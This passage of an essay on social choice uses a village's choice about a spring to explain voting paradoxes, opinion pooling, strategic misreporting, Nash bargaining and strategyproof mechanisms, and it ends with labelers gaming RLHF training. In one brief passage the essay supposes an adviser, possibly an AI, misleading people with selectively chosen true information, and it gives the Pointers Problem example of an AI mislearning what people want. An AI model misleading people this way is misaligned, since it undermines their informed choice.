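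Mongin asks whether an outsider has to endorse what people agree on, while Sunstein asks how people who disagree can make decisions together. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say explicitly that they object only to society using the men's agreement to justify the duel, not to the duel taking place.

People who act together for contradictory reasons are still in conflict. Once the bridge opens, one of the groups will probably find that it was wrong and may regret its support, so the agreement may not bring the lasting peace that Sunstein hopes for. People who politely avoid discussing their reasons are also less likely to notice the contradiction.

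People can also agree on a voting rule for conflicting reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all agree to decide it by a two-thirds rule, because each side believes that more than two-thirds of the voters agree with it. They could find out that one side was wrong by asking a few voters. The villagers might also accept a voting rule because each of them expected to win, so before agreeing they should compare their expectations about anything they can check.

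What they should do is less clear when they can't check the contradiction. Suppose Ana supports the Channel because she thinks the spirit likes moving water, and Ben supports it because he thinks there is no spirit to offend. At least one of them is wrong, but they may never observe anything that shows which. Sunstein's approach seems better here, because the agreement can last and the village might never act if it had to settle the question first.

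The answer may also depend on who bears the consequences. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, imagines two partners considering an investment that will pay back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the first event a 90% chance and the second a 10% chance, and the other does the reverse. Both therefore give the investment a 9% chance of success, just too low to be worthwhile, but they disagree about which event is unlikely. If they averaged their estimates for each event, they would give each event a 50% chance and the investment a 25% chance, and they would invest.

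Nehring thinks that partners using their own money should follow their unanimous preference and decline. Their disagreement doesn't prove that either is irrational, and even if one of them is, people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs. But if they are trustees investing for a child, their preferences matter only as evidence about what would be good for the child, so they could be right to use the 25% estimate and invest, although each of them would have declined. The villagers are partly like the partners and partly like the trustees, because their grandchildren will also depend on the spring. If Ana and Ben expect very different amounts of water from the Channel, their agreement to dig it is a better reason to accept the risk themselves than to impose it on their grandchildren.

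## What is lost when only scores are combined

The villagers' scores didn't show whether Ana and Ben expected the same flow from the Channel, because a score combines what a person expects with how much they value it. Ana's 7 for the Channel could mean a 70% chance of a peaceful spirit or a guaranteed half-contented one.

The difference affects what Ana should do next. If she is unsure about the spirit, she has a reason to look for more signs before the vote, because she would score the Channel at 10 if she became sure it was safe and at 0 if she became sure it wasn't. If she is certain that the spirit is half-contented, more signs won't help, and she would do better to ask for a different design.

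In Savage's theory, as Mongin explains, someone's preferences among all possible acts reveal their probabilities exactly, and their utilities apart from the zero and unit of the scale. But the list of acts has to be enormous. It would include bets such as "Ana gets a goat if the spirit is at peace", which the villagers could never settle to Ben's satisfaction. Three actions are far too few to separate Ana's beliefs from her values. (They are also too few to expose a lie about either.)

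### Evidence that stays private

People can all be wrong about an action because each has only part of the evidence. Mongin's example uses an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball and put it back, without seeing what the other drew. They then tell an observer, who saw neither draw, how likely they think it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total (zero or two). Everyone knows the proportions and the procedure.

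Suppose two people each draw a ball, one ball in ten is white, and each person reports the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who draws white reports 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who draws black reports 90%. If both report 10%, both must have drawn white, so an observer can be certain that the total is even. Averaging their reports would give 10%.

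The two people agree about the probability itself, so this isn't spurious unanimity. This case is Mongin's reason for denying that a group must follow its members, even when they share both beliefs and values. The problem disappears here if the two people hear each other's reports, because each can then work out what the other drew. Mongin conjectures that no fixed number of rounds of reporting would be enough in every case.

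The same thing could happen in the village. Suppose Ben and Chen are considering a footbridge that will stand only if the ground is the same on both banks. The ground is usually rock, but one bank in ten is sand. Ben tests one bank and Chen tests the other, and both find sand. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the banks match. If a standing bridge is worth 10 to each of them, a collapsed one 0 and no bridge 5, they both score the bridge at 1. Any scheme that respects unanimous preferences will reject it, although both would score it at 10 if they shared their test results.

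Someone who knew how much Ben and Chen wanted a bridge could infer from their scores that there was sand. The scores alone aren't enough, because Ben could have given the same score if he had found rock but didn't care much for bridges.

Ben and Chen need to tell each other what they found, not just report their probabilities separately from their values. Pivato and Tchouante point out that averaging probabilities also hides private information.

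### Mistakes about what everyone can see

A person who predicts badly can vote against their own values. Suppose the Dam would hold back so much water that the stream below it would be empty every July. Ben hasn't realised this. If he had, he would give the wetland only a 20% chance of staying healthy, and his score for the Dam would be 2 instead of 10.

With Ben's mistaken score, the Dam wins under plurality, pairwise majority and the Borda count. With the corrected score, he ranks the Channel first, and it wins under pairwise majority and the Borda count, while plurality gives a three-way tie. Ben's mistake therefore leaves him 5 points worse off by his own values, and the others could not detect it from his ballot.

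*The Pointers Problem* raises this difficulty for an AI system that asks people to rank the actions it could take. People may not have time to work out all the effects of an action, and their world models may predict those effects badly. The action may not even fit into their world model, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern person's.

### Options that nobody has scored

If somebody suggests digging a well on the hillside instead, the village can't tell from the nine scores for the Dam, the Channel and Leave what anyone would think of the well.

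Ana might score the well at 10 if she believes that the spirit minds only changes to its pool, or at 0 if she believes that it minds people taking water from anywhere on the hill. Her existing scores fit both beliefs. Ben's existing scores don't show how he would score the well either. A well would save the wetland if it is failing because the villagers take too much water from the stream, but would do nothing if winter floods are washing it out.

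The villagers can score the well once somebody suggests it. But a planner who understood their beliefs and values could search for options that suit all of them, whereas a planner with only the nine scores would have to guess at options and keep asking the villagers to score them. That takes a lot of work when there are thousands of possible designs, or when the village is choosing a policy for the next ten years.

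### Decisions without consistent reasons

A group that combines only its members' conclusions may reach a decision that doesn't fit what most of them believe. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it.

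| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant is found not liable if the judges vote on the conclusion, but liable if they vote on the premises and apply the law to the results.

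The problem isn't limited to majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet all of these conditions when a group has to judge two independent claims and whether both are true:

- The rule works for every combination of consistent judgments that the members might hold.
- Everyone counts equally.
- The group's judgment of each claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
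- The group's judgments are complete and consistent, and include everything that follows from them.

The three judges show why. Two of them accept that the contract was valid, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that these claims aren't both true. A rule that treats all judges the same and all statements the same must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because rejecting the third means holding that both claims are true, and the court has rejected each of them.

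Groups can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. They can let one person settle difficult cases, or endorse only claims that have very large majorities. With three claims, List and Pettit's safe threshold is more than two thirds. In a court of three, that requires unanimity, and these judges don't all agree on any of the claims. Majority voting also works if an odd number of people can be lined up so that each claim's supporters are all on one side of its opponents, because the majority's judgments then match those of the person in the middle.

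Another solution is to vote on the premises, but this can override a unanimous group. In List and Pettit's second example, three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has majority support, so a vote on the premises would take away everyone's pay rise.

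Which method is better depends partly on whether there is a right answer to find. Bovens and Rabinowicz assume there is, and find that voting on premises is always better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons. If the reasons don't matter, voting on premises is usually still better, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, also find that a group with common interests pools its information better by voting on premises.

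The villagers have different interests and share only some premises. They could vote on whether the stream would be empty in July, but Ben can't sensibly vote on whether the spirit would be at peace. In an action-based scheme, people vote on conclusions and can keep their reasons to themselves, as Sunstein's judges do.

The lack of consistent reasons may do little harm in a single decision about a spring, but it matters more when decisions build on one another. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority could easily refuse.

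### Correcting predictions before people score

An adviser who predicts better than the villagers could help them before they score the actions. The adviser might be a hydrologist or an AI system. To see what the adviser could correct, we can split each person's score into two parts. Let $o$ stand for everything that all the villagers could observe after an action, such as the July flow and the number of frogs. Then

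$$\text{score}_i(a) = \sum_o P_i(o \mid a)\; E_i[u_i \mid o, a].$$

The first factor is the probability person $i$ assigns to each set of observations if the village takes action $a$. The second is how good $i$ would expect things to be, given those observations. The adviser replaces the first factor with a better forecast, and each person supplies the second.

Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 75% chance that the Dam would leave the stream empty in July. Ben values the Dam at 2 if that happens and at 10 if it doesn't, so his score for the Dam becomes 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4. He now prefers the Channel, although the adviser hasn't told him how to value wetlands. The adviser could also collect the soil tests for the footbridge, or forecast how a well would affect the stream so that everyone could score the well.

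This helps a lot, but the villagers should choose which observations the adviser forecasts. *The Pointers Problem* describes a hypothetical AI that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds. People don't notice a genocide in an obscure country unless the pictures include it, so the AI concludes that they mainly want to keep mass graves out of the news. An adviser could mislead Ben in the same way, without saying anything false, by giving him only the yearly average flow.

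Better forecasts can also change what Ana expects of the spirit. In the earlier example, she scored the Channel 7 based on a 20% chance of dead birds, which would lower her score to 2, and an 80% chance of none, which would raise it to 8.25. If the adviser tests the water and puts the chance of dead birds at 4%, her score rises to 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 8.25 = 8.

That assumes she still reads the birds the same way. She might instead keep her score at 7, deciding that if a water test can predict when birds will die, their deaths aren't a sign from the spirit. The forecast doesn't determine which response is right. If the adviser chose for her, it would revise her beliefs about spirits as well as about birds.

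The adviser can't correct Ana's 70% chance of peace the way it corrected Ben's forecast for July. The villagers can see whether the stream is empty, but no observation they all accept would show whether the spirit is at peace. If the adviser's own model doesn't include the spirit, the adviser has no better probability to offer. Like the planner who tried to list every combined outcome, it could only substitute a fixed number, and Ana would lose her say in the decision.

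This is the pointers problem again. Anyone who "corrects" the spirit's peace gives Ana a different world model and decides what she should care about in it. Ana may do that for herself after talking to the adviser, but she would be changing her mind rather than improving her forecast.

### Filling in missing opinions

Another approach is to merge everyone's beliefs, including those about things that only some people have considered. Pettigrew (2022) looks for a rule that can do this in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*.

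In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate the problem with two climate scientists, Xia and Yoaav, who are forecasting how far the sea will rise in ten years.

| | Under 1 cm | 1–2 cm | Over 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia | 10% | 30% | No opinion stated |
| Yoaav | No opinion stated | 50% | 40% |

One method looks for the consistent set of probabilities closest to the ones Xia and Yoaav stated. Measured by squared distance, that set is 14%, 42% and 44%. But the three probabilities must add up to 100%, so Yoaav is committed to 10% for a rise under 1 cm, just as Xia is, and it is odd for the group to say 14%. Pettigrew requires a rule to give the same result whether or not people state the probabilities they are already committed to. If we fill in both gaps and then average, we get 10%, 40% and 50% instead.

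People sometimes state only some of their probabilities, leaving the others undetermined. Suppose one person gives 80% to the first of three possibilities, another gives 80% to the second, and neither says anything more. Pettigrew's rule fills in each person's missing probabilities as evenly as possible, by choosing those with the greatest entropy (a standard measure of how spread out probabilities are), and then combines the results. The first person gets 80%, 10% and 10%, the second gets 10%, 80% and 10%, and their average is 45%, 45% and 10%. Making the average itself as even as possible would instead give 40%, 40% and 20%, as though each person had ruled out the other's favourite.

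Pettigrew defends this caution for people who speak for a group. The lead author of a scientific paper, for example, shouldn't attribute more opinions to the co-authors than the task requires.

The rule assumes that everybody's claims describe one common set of possible worlds, which the villagers don't have. If we applied it anyway, Ben and Chen would each get a 50% probability that the spirit is at peace, whatever the village does. Averaging these with Ana's probabilities gives 33% for the Dam, 57% for the Channel and 67% for Leave, so Ana's scores become 3.3, 5.7 and 6.7.

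Now suppose all three agree about the wetland and the families, so Ben's and Chen's scores stay the same. The totals are 23.3 for the Dam, 20.7 for the Channel and 6.7 for Leave. The Dam wins, although the Channel had the highest total before. Ben and Chen have weakened Ana's claim by having no opinion about it. The rule also misrepresents Ben as undecided about the spirit's mood, when his model contains no spirit.

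Even when people share a set of worlds, merging their beliefs and values separately can make the group's choice depend on how finely it describes those worlds. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, a group is deciding whether to see a film called *Ocean*. The group prefers to go if it treats "we see the film" as a single outcome, but its pooled probabilities lead it to prefer staying at home if it distinguishes between *Ocean* being a nature documentary and being about a casino heist. In some cases, the preference flips back and forth as the description gets more detailed.

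The group could avoid this by describing everything that any member cares about, but Elkin and Pettigrew think that isn't feasible. Even the decision to take an umbrella could depend on the size and temperature of the raindrops. Scoring actions avoids the problem, because a person with consistent beliefs and values gives an action the same score however finely they describe its results.

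## How people can gain by misreporting

An action-based scheme cannot detect whether a score comes from a belief or a value, or whether it is honest. We have assumed that Ana, Ben and Chen always report truthfully, but each could sometimes do better by lying about a ranking, a score or a forecast.

### Lying about a ranking

Under the Borda count, the Dam, Ana's worst option, beat the Channel by 4 points to 3. If she had ranked the Channel first and Leave second, the Channel would have tied with the Dam at 4 points each. If the village broke the tie with a coin toss, she could expect a score of 3.5 instead of 0.

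Ben and Chen could block this by ranking the Channel last, below Leave. But if Ana then voted honestly, Leave would get 2 points from her and 1 from each of them, and would tie with the Dam. Ben and Chen would then face a coin toss worth 5 on average, instead of the certain 10 they would have had by voting honestly.

A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misstating their preferences, however the others vote. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. It can be strategyproof only if it meets at least one of these conditions:

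- One person always gets their favourite among the options that could win.
- No more than two options can ever win.

With two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. With three or more options, someone can sometimes gain by lying under every rule except a dictatorship.

In some cases, nobody can gain by misreporting. Under plurality, for example, two of the three villagers vote for the Dam, so Ana can't change the result. But in the majority cycle described earlier, each option was one villager's first choice, so sincere votes would tie. Ana could vote for the Channel, her second choice, and make it win outright. She would get 7 instead of the 5.7 she could expect from a random tie-break.

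Gibbard's proof applies to any procedure, not just voting, in which people choose among moves and their choices together determine the result without chance. Only trivial procedures guarantee that everyone has a move that is best whatever the others do. The theorem therefore still applies if the village replaces the vote with bids or several rounds of offers.

### Drawing a ballot from a hat

Under some voting rules that use chance, nobody can gain by lying. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) gives two examples. The village could draw one ballot at random and follow that voter's first choice, or it could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.

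| Method | Result at the spring | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a ballot | 2/3 Dam, 1/3 Leave | 3.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Draw two options, then vote | 2/3 Dam, 1/3 Channel | 2.3 | 9 | 9.3 |
| Dig the Channel | Channel | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is a random mixture of rules, each of which either counts only one person's ballot or chooses between only two fixed options.

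Drawing two options can lead to a plainly bad choice. If the list included three routes for the Channel, the village might draw Routes 2 and 3 and have to dig Route 2, although everyone prefers Route 1. Gibbard showed that if a rule must never choose an option that everybody ranks below another, and there are at least three options, only random ballots are strategyproof. (Some people's ballots can have a higher chance of being drawn than others'.)

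Random ballots can still leave everyone worse off than they could have been. At the spring, the Channel has no chance of winning because nobody ranks it first. Gibbard proved that if we also require that no other lottery be better for everyone, the only strategyproof rule left is to make one person dictator.

The villagers could agree before the draw that they will all vote for the Channel, but they could bluff while making that deal. Ana could say that she would prefer the draw unless the others give her something more. Honest voting also depends on holding a real lottery, which some moral parliaments only pretend to do.

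The economist Aanund Hylland proved that even when people report scores as well as rankings, random ballots are still the only strategyproof method if an option that is everyone's favourite must be certain to win. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof and an example of the drawback. A thousand people each have a different favourite among 1,001 options, and they all rank the remaining option second. Random ballots never choose that option, even if everybody finds it almost perfect.

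The theorem assumes that people's scores can differ by any amount, however small. Dutta and colleagues found other rules under which lying never helps, for people who can't notice very small differences. These rules become more like random ballots as the smallest noticeable difference shrinks. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) proposes a weaker requirement that rules out gains from lying only for voters whose utilities are in a set chosen in advance.

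The villagers could also vote honestly on some narrower questions. Suppose they have agreed to dig a channel and only need to choose its depth. Ana wants 1 metre, Ben 2 and Chen 3, and each likes a depth less the further it is from their favourite. If the village takes the median, it digs to 2 metres. Ana can't make the channel shallower by asking for half a metre, because the median would still be 2. She could if the village used the average. The median works even though the villagers have different world models, because they can all measure depth and don't have to explain why they want a particular one.

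### Exaggerating scores

If the village adds up scores from 0 to 10, the Channel wins with 22 points, against 20 for the Dam. Ben could report 4 for the Channel instead of 7, which would cut its total to 19 and give him the Dam. Ana could respond by raising her score for the Channel to 10. Ben could then lower his to 0, so the Dam would win again by 20 points to 18, and the scores would no longer measure how good a compromise the Channel is.

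Ben might hesitate if he didn't know the others' scores, but he would still gain on average by exaggerating. In *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) assume that people know only the probabilities of the others' scores, and that nobody can pay anyone else. They prove that only a dictatorship can be efficient on average and also make honesty everyone's best policy when the others are honest.

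The proof first shows that an efficient rule must add up scores with fixed weights. If nobody is a dictator, at least one person has a positive weight of no more than half the total. That person can gain by giving their favourite the highest possible score and their least favourite the lowest, even if they hardly care which one wins. So people with mild preferences would report the same extremes as people with strong ones.

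Kikuchi and Koriyama mention an earlier version of this result by the economists Tilman Börgers and Peter Postl. In their setting, as in Ana and Ben's, two people rank three options in opposite orders, and each privately knows how much they like the middle one.

A rule could avoid rewarding exaggeration by ignoring how far apart the scores are. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) proves that voting methods can use only people's rankings if they meet a continuity condition and give no one a reason to misreport. But rankings can't show that everyone likes the Channel almost as much as their favourite.

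### Understating the compromise in a Nash bargain

The Nash bargaining outcome doesn't depend on the scale people use, so Ana can't gain by multiplying all her scores by ten. But she can still lie about where the Channel falls between her best and worst options. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that under the Nash rule, a person can gain by lying even when each person's utilities take only two values and the lie keeps the person's ranking of the options the same.

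Suppose the disagreement point is everyone's worst score, which is 0. The table shows the Nash solution when some villagers lie about the Channel and everyone else is honest. The last three columns use their true scores.

| Reported score for the Channel | Nash solution | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | Channel | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Ana says 2.6 | 90% Channel, 10% Leave | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
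| Ana says 1 | 2/3 Dam, 1/3 Leave | 3.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Ben says 1 | 52% Channel, 48% Dam | 3.6 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Ben and Chen both say 1 | 2/3 Dam, 1/3 Leave | 3.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

When Ana says 2.6, she appears to gain little from the Channel, so a small chance of Leave raises her apparent gain enough to make up for what Ben and Chen lose. If $q$ is the chance of Leave, the rule maximises

$$(2.6 + 7.4q)\times 7(1-q)\times 8(1-q),$$

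which is highest when $q$ is about 0.1.

Her lie is risky, though. Any report above 3.33 still leads to the Channel for certain. Her best lie is about 2.53, which is worth 7.32 to her. If she reports 2.5 or less, the Channel looks so poor that the rule replaces it with a lottery between the Dam and Leave. She can gain at most about 0.3 points and could lose 3.7 by reporting slightly too low. She would have to know the others' scores very precisely to make the lie worthwhile.

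Ben can lie more safely because Chen also wants the Dam. He can say that the Channel is worth only 1 to him and gain 1.4 points. Chen gains from this lie too, and each of them would prefer the other to be the one who lies. If they both lie, they end up with 6.7 each, less than they would have got by being honest.

In all these lies, people claim to be more willing to gamble than they are. Ana's 2.6 implies that she would give up the Channel for a gamble with a 26% chance of Leave, when she would need a 70% chance. Because the Nash solution gives less to risk-averse people, they can gain by hiding their aversion.

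The economists Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian studied this in 1979 for two people dividing a single good. They assumed that people could report any degree of aversion to risk but couldn't claim to enjoy it. Each person then does best to report no aversion, whatever the other reports, and they divide the good equally. In 1981 Joel Sobel extended the analysis to several goods. When both people distort their utilities, the possible results include those they would reach by trading in a market from equal starting incomes.

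Lying can therefore lead to a reasonable result when people can divide and trade things. But the villagers have only three actions, and if Ben and Chen both lie, everyone loses the compromise.

### Threats

People can also change a Nash bargain by changing what will happen if it fails. In 1953 Nash extended the theory by letting each side first choose a threat that it would have to carry out if they didn't agree. The threats then determine the disagreement point.

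Suppose Ben threatens to tip rubble into the spirit's pool if the talks fail. Ana would score that at −10. Ben and Chen think the rubble would make no difference to the wetland or the families, so their scores without a bargain stay at 0. The threat alone changes the Nash solution from the Channel to a 62% chance of the Dam and a 38% chance of the Channel. Ben's expected score rises from 7 to 8.9, and Ana's falls from 7 to 2.6.

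People with different ontologies can sometimes threaten each other with outcomes they wouldn't mind themselves. Ben's model doesn't include the spirit, so he can threaten to upset it, which would be terrible in Ana's model but harmless in his own. If he believed in the spirit, he might be afraid to upset it. Ana could make a similar threat against Ben if she knew of something that would ruin the wetland without bothering the spirit.

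The village could decide in advance that failed talks will lead to a random draw, and ignore threats when it works out the bargain. This works only if the village can stop people from carrying out their threats. Otherwise, Ana still has to worry about the rubble, whatever disagreement point the rule uses.

People can also lie about how a breakdown would affect them. When Ana honestly scored a breakdown at 6, because a long quarrel would upset the spirit, the Nash solution was worth 7.3 to her. If she said the quarrel wouldn't matter and scored a breakdown at 10, the solution would be Leave, which she values at 10.

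### False forecasts

In the cake example, Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. An efficient policy shifts weight towards whoever predicts the colour better. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs, but if the robot has to ask them, each has a reason to lie.

Suppose they have equal starting weights and Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so she still gets the whole cake. If it is green, her weight is 0.25 and Bob's is 0.45. That is close enough for the robot to split the cake, whereas Bob would have got all of it if she had been honest. By their true beliefs, Alice now expects

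$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 20 = 29,$$

and Bob expects 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Each cell of the table shows Alice's expected utility and then Bob's.

| | Bob is honest | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice claims 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each do better by lying, whichever of these claims the other makes. But if both lie, the robot always splits the cake, and they lose the bet they both wanted. Alice's lie doesn't need to be very precise, because any claim between 20% and 55% for red has the same effect when Bob is honest.

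The midwinter bet at the spring, which was worth 9 to each villager, has the same weakness. Suppose Ben is 90% sure of low water but says 70%. With equal starting weights, he keeps enough influence after high water to change the decision from Leave to the Channel, and the village still builds the Dam after low water. His expected score rises to 9.7, while Ana's falls to 6.3, less than the 7 she would have got from digging the Channel without a bet.

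### Claims that nobody can check

If Ben forecasts the water level every year, the others can at least compare his forecasts with the actual levels. They still can't tell a lie from an honest mistake, but they can give his forecasts less weight if they are often wrong.

Claims about a hidden variable are harder to check. If Ana says the Channel has only a 26% chance of keeping the spirit at peace, the village can dig it and still not find out whether the spirit is at peace. The village can't check her record either, because she was also the only judge of the spirit's mood the last time somebody dug.

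Sometimes a claim about a hidden variable has consequences that other people can observe. Ana's honest score of 7 for the Channel, for example, was an average of 2 with dead birds and 8.25 without them, weighted by a 20% chance of dead birds. She could justify a false score of 2.6 by claiming a 90% chance of dead birds, but the others could then test the water and count the birds.

But Ana can avoid the test. She can keep her honest 20% forecast and say that she would score the Channel at 1 with dead birds and at 3 without them, which also averages 2.6. Her forecast is now accurate, and she lies only about how good each outcome would be. If somebody challenges her belief that the spirit dislikes digging, she can say that she is fairly sure it wouldn't mind much, but that even slight displeasure matters a great deal to her, and her score stays at 2.6.

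This also makes it hard to accuse anyone of lying. Ana might really have come to think the Channel was worth only 2.6. If the village punished scores that seemed unreasonable to most people, it would punish her for having an unusual ontology even if she was honest.

### Giving people a reason to be honest

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, found a way to make honesty the best policy while staying fairly close to the Nash solution. Their partial allocation mechanism divides up goods such as money or land. It first works out the Nash solution, $x^*$, which maximises the product of everyone's reported values. Then, for each person $i$, it works out the Nash solution that the others would have reached without that person, $x^*_{-i}$. Person $i$ receives only a fraction of their share in $x^*$:

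$$f_i = \frac{\text{product of the others' values in } x^*}{\text{product of the others' values in } x^*_{-i}}.$$

The more someone's presence costs the others, the less they keep. The mechanism throws away the rest.

Nobody gains by lying. If Ana is a participant, the denominator of her fraction doesn't depend on what she reports. Her final value is her true value for her share, times the others' reported values, divided by that denominator. The numerator is the Nash product computed with her true values. If she reports honestly, the mechanism chooses the division that maximizes this product, so no lie can do better.

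Everyone gets at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of what the Nash solution would have given them. With two people who count equally, the guarantee is half. Cole and colleagues also proved that, with $n$ people, no method under which nobody can gain by misreporting can guarantee everyone more than $(n+1)/2n$ of their Nash value. This limit is three quarters for two people and falls towards a half as the number of people grows.

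The amount thrown away to prevent misreporting can be large. Suppose the villagers are dividing a shared budget and each wants as much as possible. The Nash solution gives each a third. Without Ana, Ben and Chen would each have had half, so she keeps (1/3 × 1/3) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2) = 4/9 of her third. Ben and Chen also keep 4/9 of theirs, so the village discards 5/9 of the budget.

The mechanism works even when people have very different world models, because each person can value a share of the budget in their own terms. But it assumes that people care only about their own shares, which would be false if Ben spent his on pumps that upset Ana's spirit. It also assumes that a fraction of a share is worth that fraction of its value, and that the village can withhold part of one person's share without affecting anyone else. The village can't do this with the Channel, because it can't give Ben a whole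 channel and Ana part of one.

In theory, the villagers could use a penalty that matters only in Ana's model. The formula would let her keep 56% of the Channel's value, because Ben and Chen's product is 7 × 8 = 56 with her and 10 × 10 = 100 without her. The villagers could dig the Channel and then hold a lottery with a 44% chance of doing something to the pool that would upset the spirit. Ana's expected score would be 3.9 if she was honest about the Channel and 3.3 if she said 2.6. But this penalty is cruel, and it relies on Ana to say what would upset the spirit, so she could name something she knew was harmless.

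A gentler approach is to make many decisions together. Kikuchi and Koriyama describe a 2007 result by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein that linking many independent copies of a decision can come close to any efficient rule. The method limits how often people can make each claim. Suppose the village has twelve similar springs, and everyone knows that Ana usually values a channel at 7 for half of them and at 3 for the rest. She must report six 7s and six 3s. If she reports 3 for a spring where her true score is 7, she has to report 7 for one where it is 3. She does best to report 3 for the springs where she values the channel least.

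This method is attractive for people with different ontologies because nobody has to check any single claim about the spirit. But the village has to know how often Ana has each kind of preference, and most of its evidence comes from her. Her preferences also have to be independent across decisions. If Ana learned that the spirit disliked digging everywhere, she would value all twelve channels at 3 and would have to lie about six of them to meet the quota. The method also relies on many similar decisions, so it doesn't suit a decision about the village's only spring.

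Forecasts about shared observations are easier to deal with, because the village can reward accuracy. Suppose Alice states a probability $q$ that the cake is red and receives a prize of

$$1 - (o-q)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if it is red and 0 if it is green. If her true probability is $p$, stating $q$ instead reduces her expected prize by $(p-q)^2$, so she does best to state $p$. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules.

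The prize has to be large enough that she would lose more of it by lying to the robot than she would gain from the lie. A false forecast just under 55% gains her 2 points of utility and reduces her prize by (0.9 − 0.55)² = 0.1225 of its full value. The full prize would have to be worth more than 16 points to her, which is over half the value of a whole cake. It would have to come from outside the bargain, and Bob would need one too.

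This method requires that everyone eventually see the result and agree about it. People with different world models can do this for the cake's colour or the water level, but not for the spirit's peace, so the method can't reward Ana for an accurate statement about the spirit. She can also still lie about how much she values each result.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, which uses payments to encourage honest reports when there is no known right answer. The payment usually depends on how a person's report compares with other people's. This could work if several villagers had separately read the signs of the spirit's mood, since one honest reading would help predict another. It wouldn't work for Ana alone, because Ben has no reading to compare with hers. If the other believers were her relatives, they might agree on what to say.

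### Chatbots trained by people who may lie

The same problems arise when companies train chatbots on people's choices between answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that labelers have a reason to misreport once they understand how the company combines their choices. Ordinary training is close to a Borda count, so a labeler can use Ana's trick of moving a compromise up the ranking, or move a strong rival down.

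*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labelers, the first of whom cares only about how detailed an answer is and the second only about how polite it is. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features, while answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on politeness. If both labelers are honest, A wins because its total value is 1 and B's is 3/4. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike politeness as much as the second likes it, their reports on politeness cancel out and B wins. The first labeler's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

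In the worst case, a single dishonest labeler can make one existing method almost useless by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. Kleine Buening and colleagues used Gibbard's theorem to prove that, with $k$ labelers and no further assumptions, a strategyproof method can also do badly, achieving as little as $1/k$ of the best possible total utility.

They get better results by assuming that the chatbot's features can vary independently. Their method estimates how much each labeler cares about each feature and takes the median for that feature, as the villagers could do for the Channel's depth. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the policy with the best worst case. Labelers may still gain by lying because of this uncertainty, but the possible gain shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons each labeler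 makes, provided the comparisons cover the chatbot's possible behaviour well enough. With many labelers and enough comparisons from each, the result approaches the best possible total.

Another approach avoids Gibbard's theorem by asking about only two answers at a time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a chatbot that chooses between two answers to each of many questions. The labelers vote on each question separately, and an extra vote for an answer never makes the chatbot less likely to give it. Each labeler then does best by voting honestly, because the effects of the different questions on each person add up.

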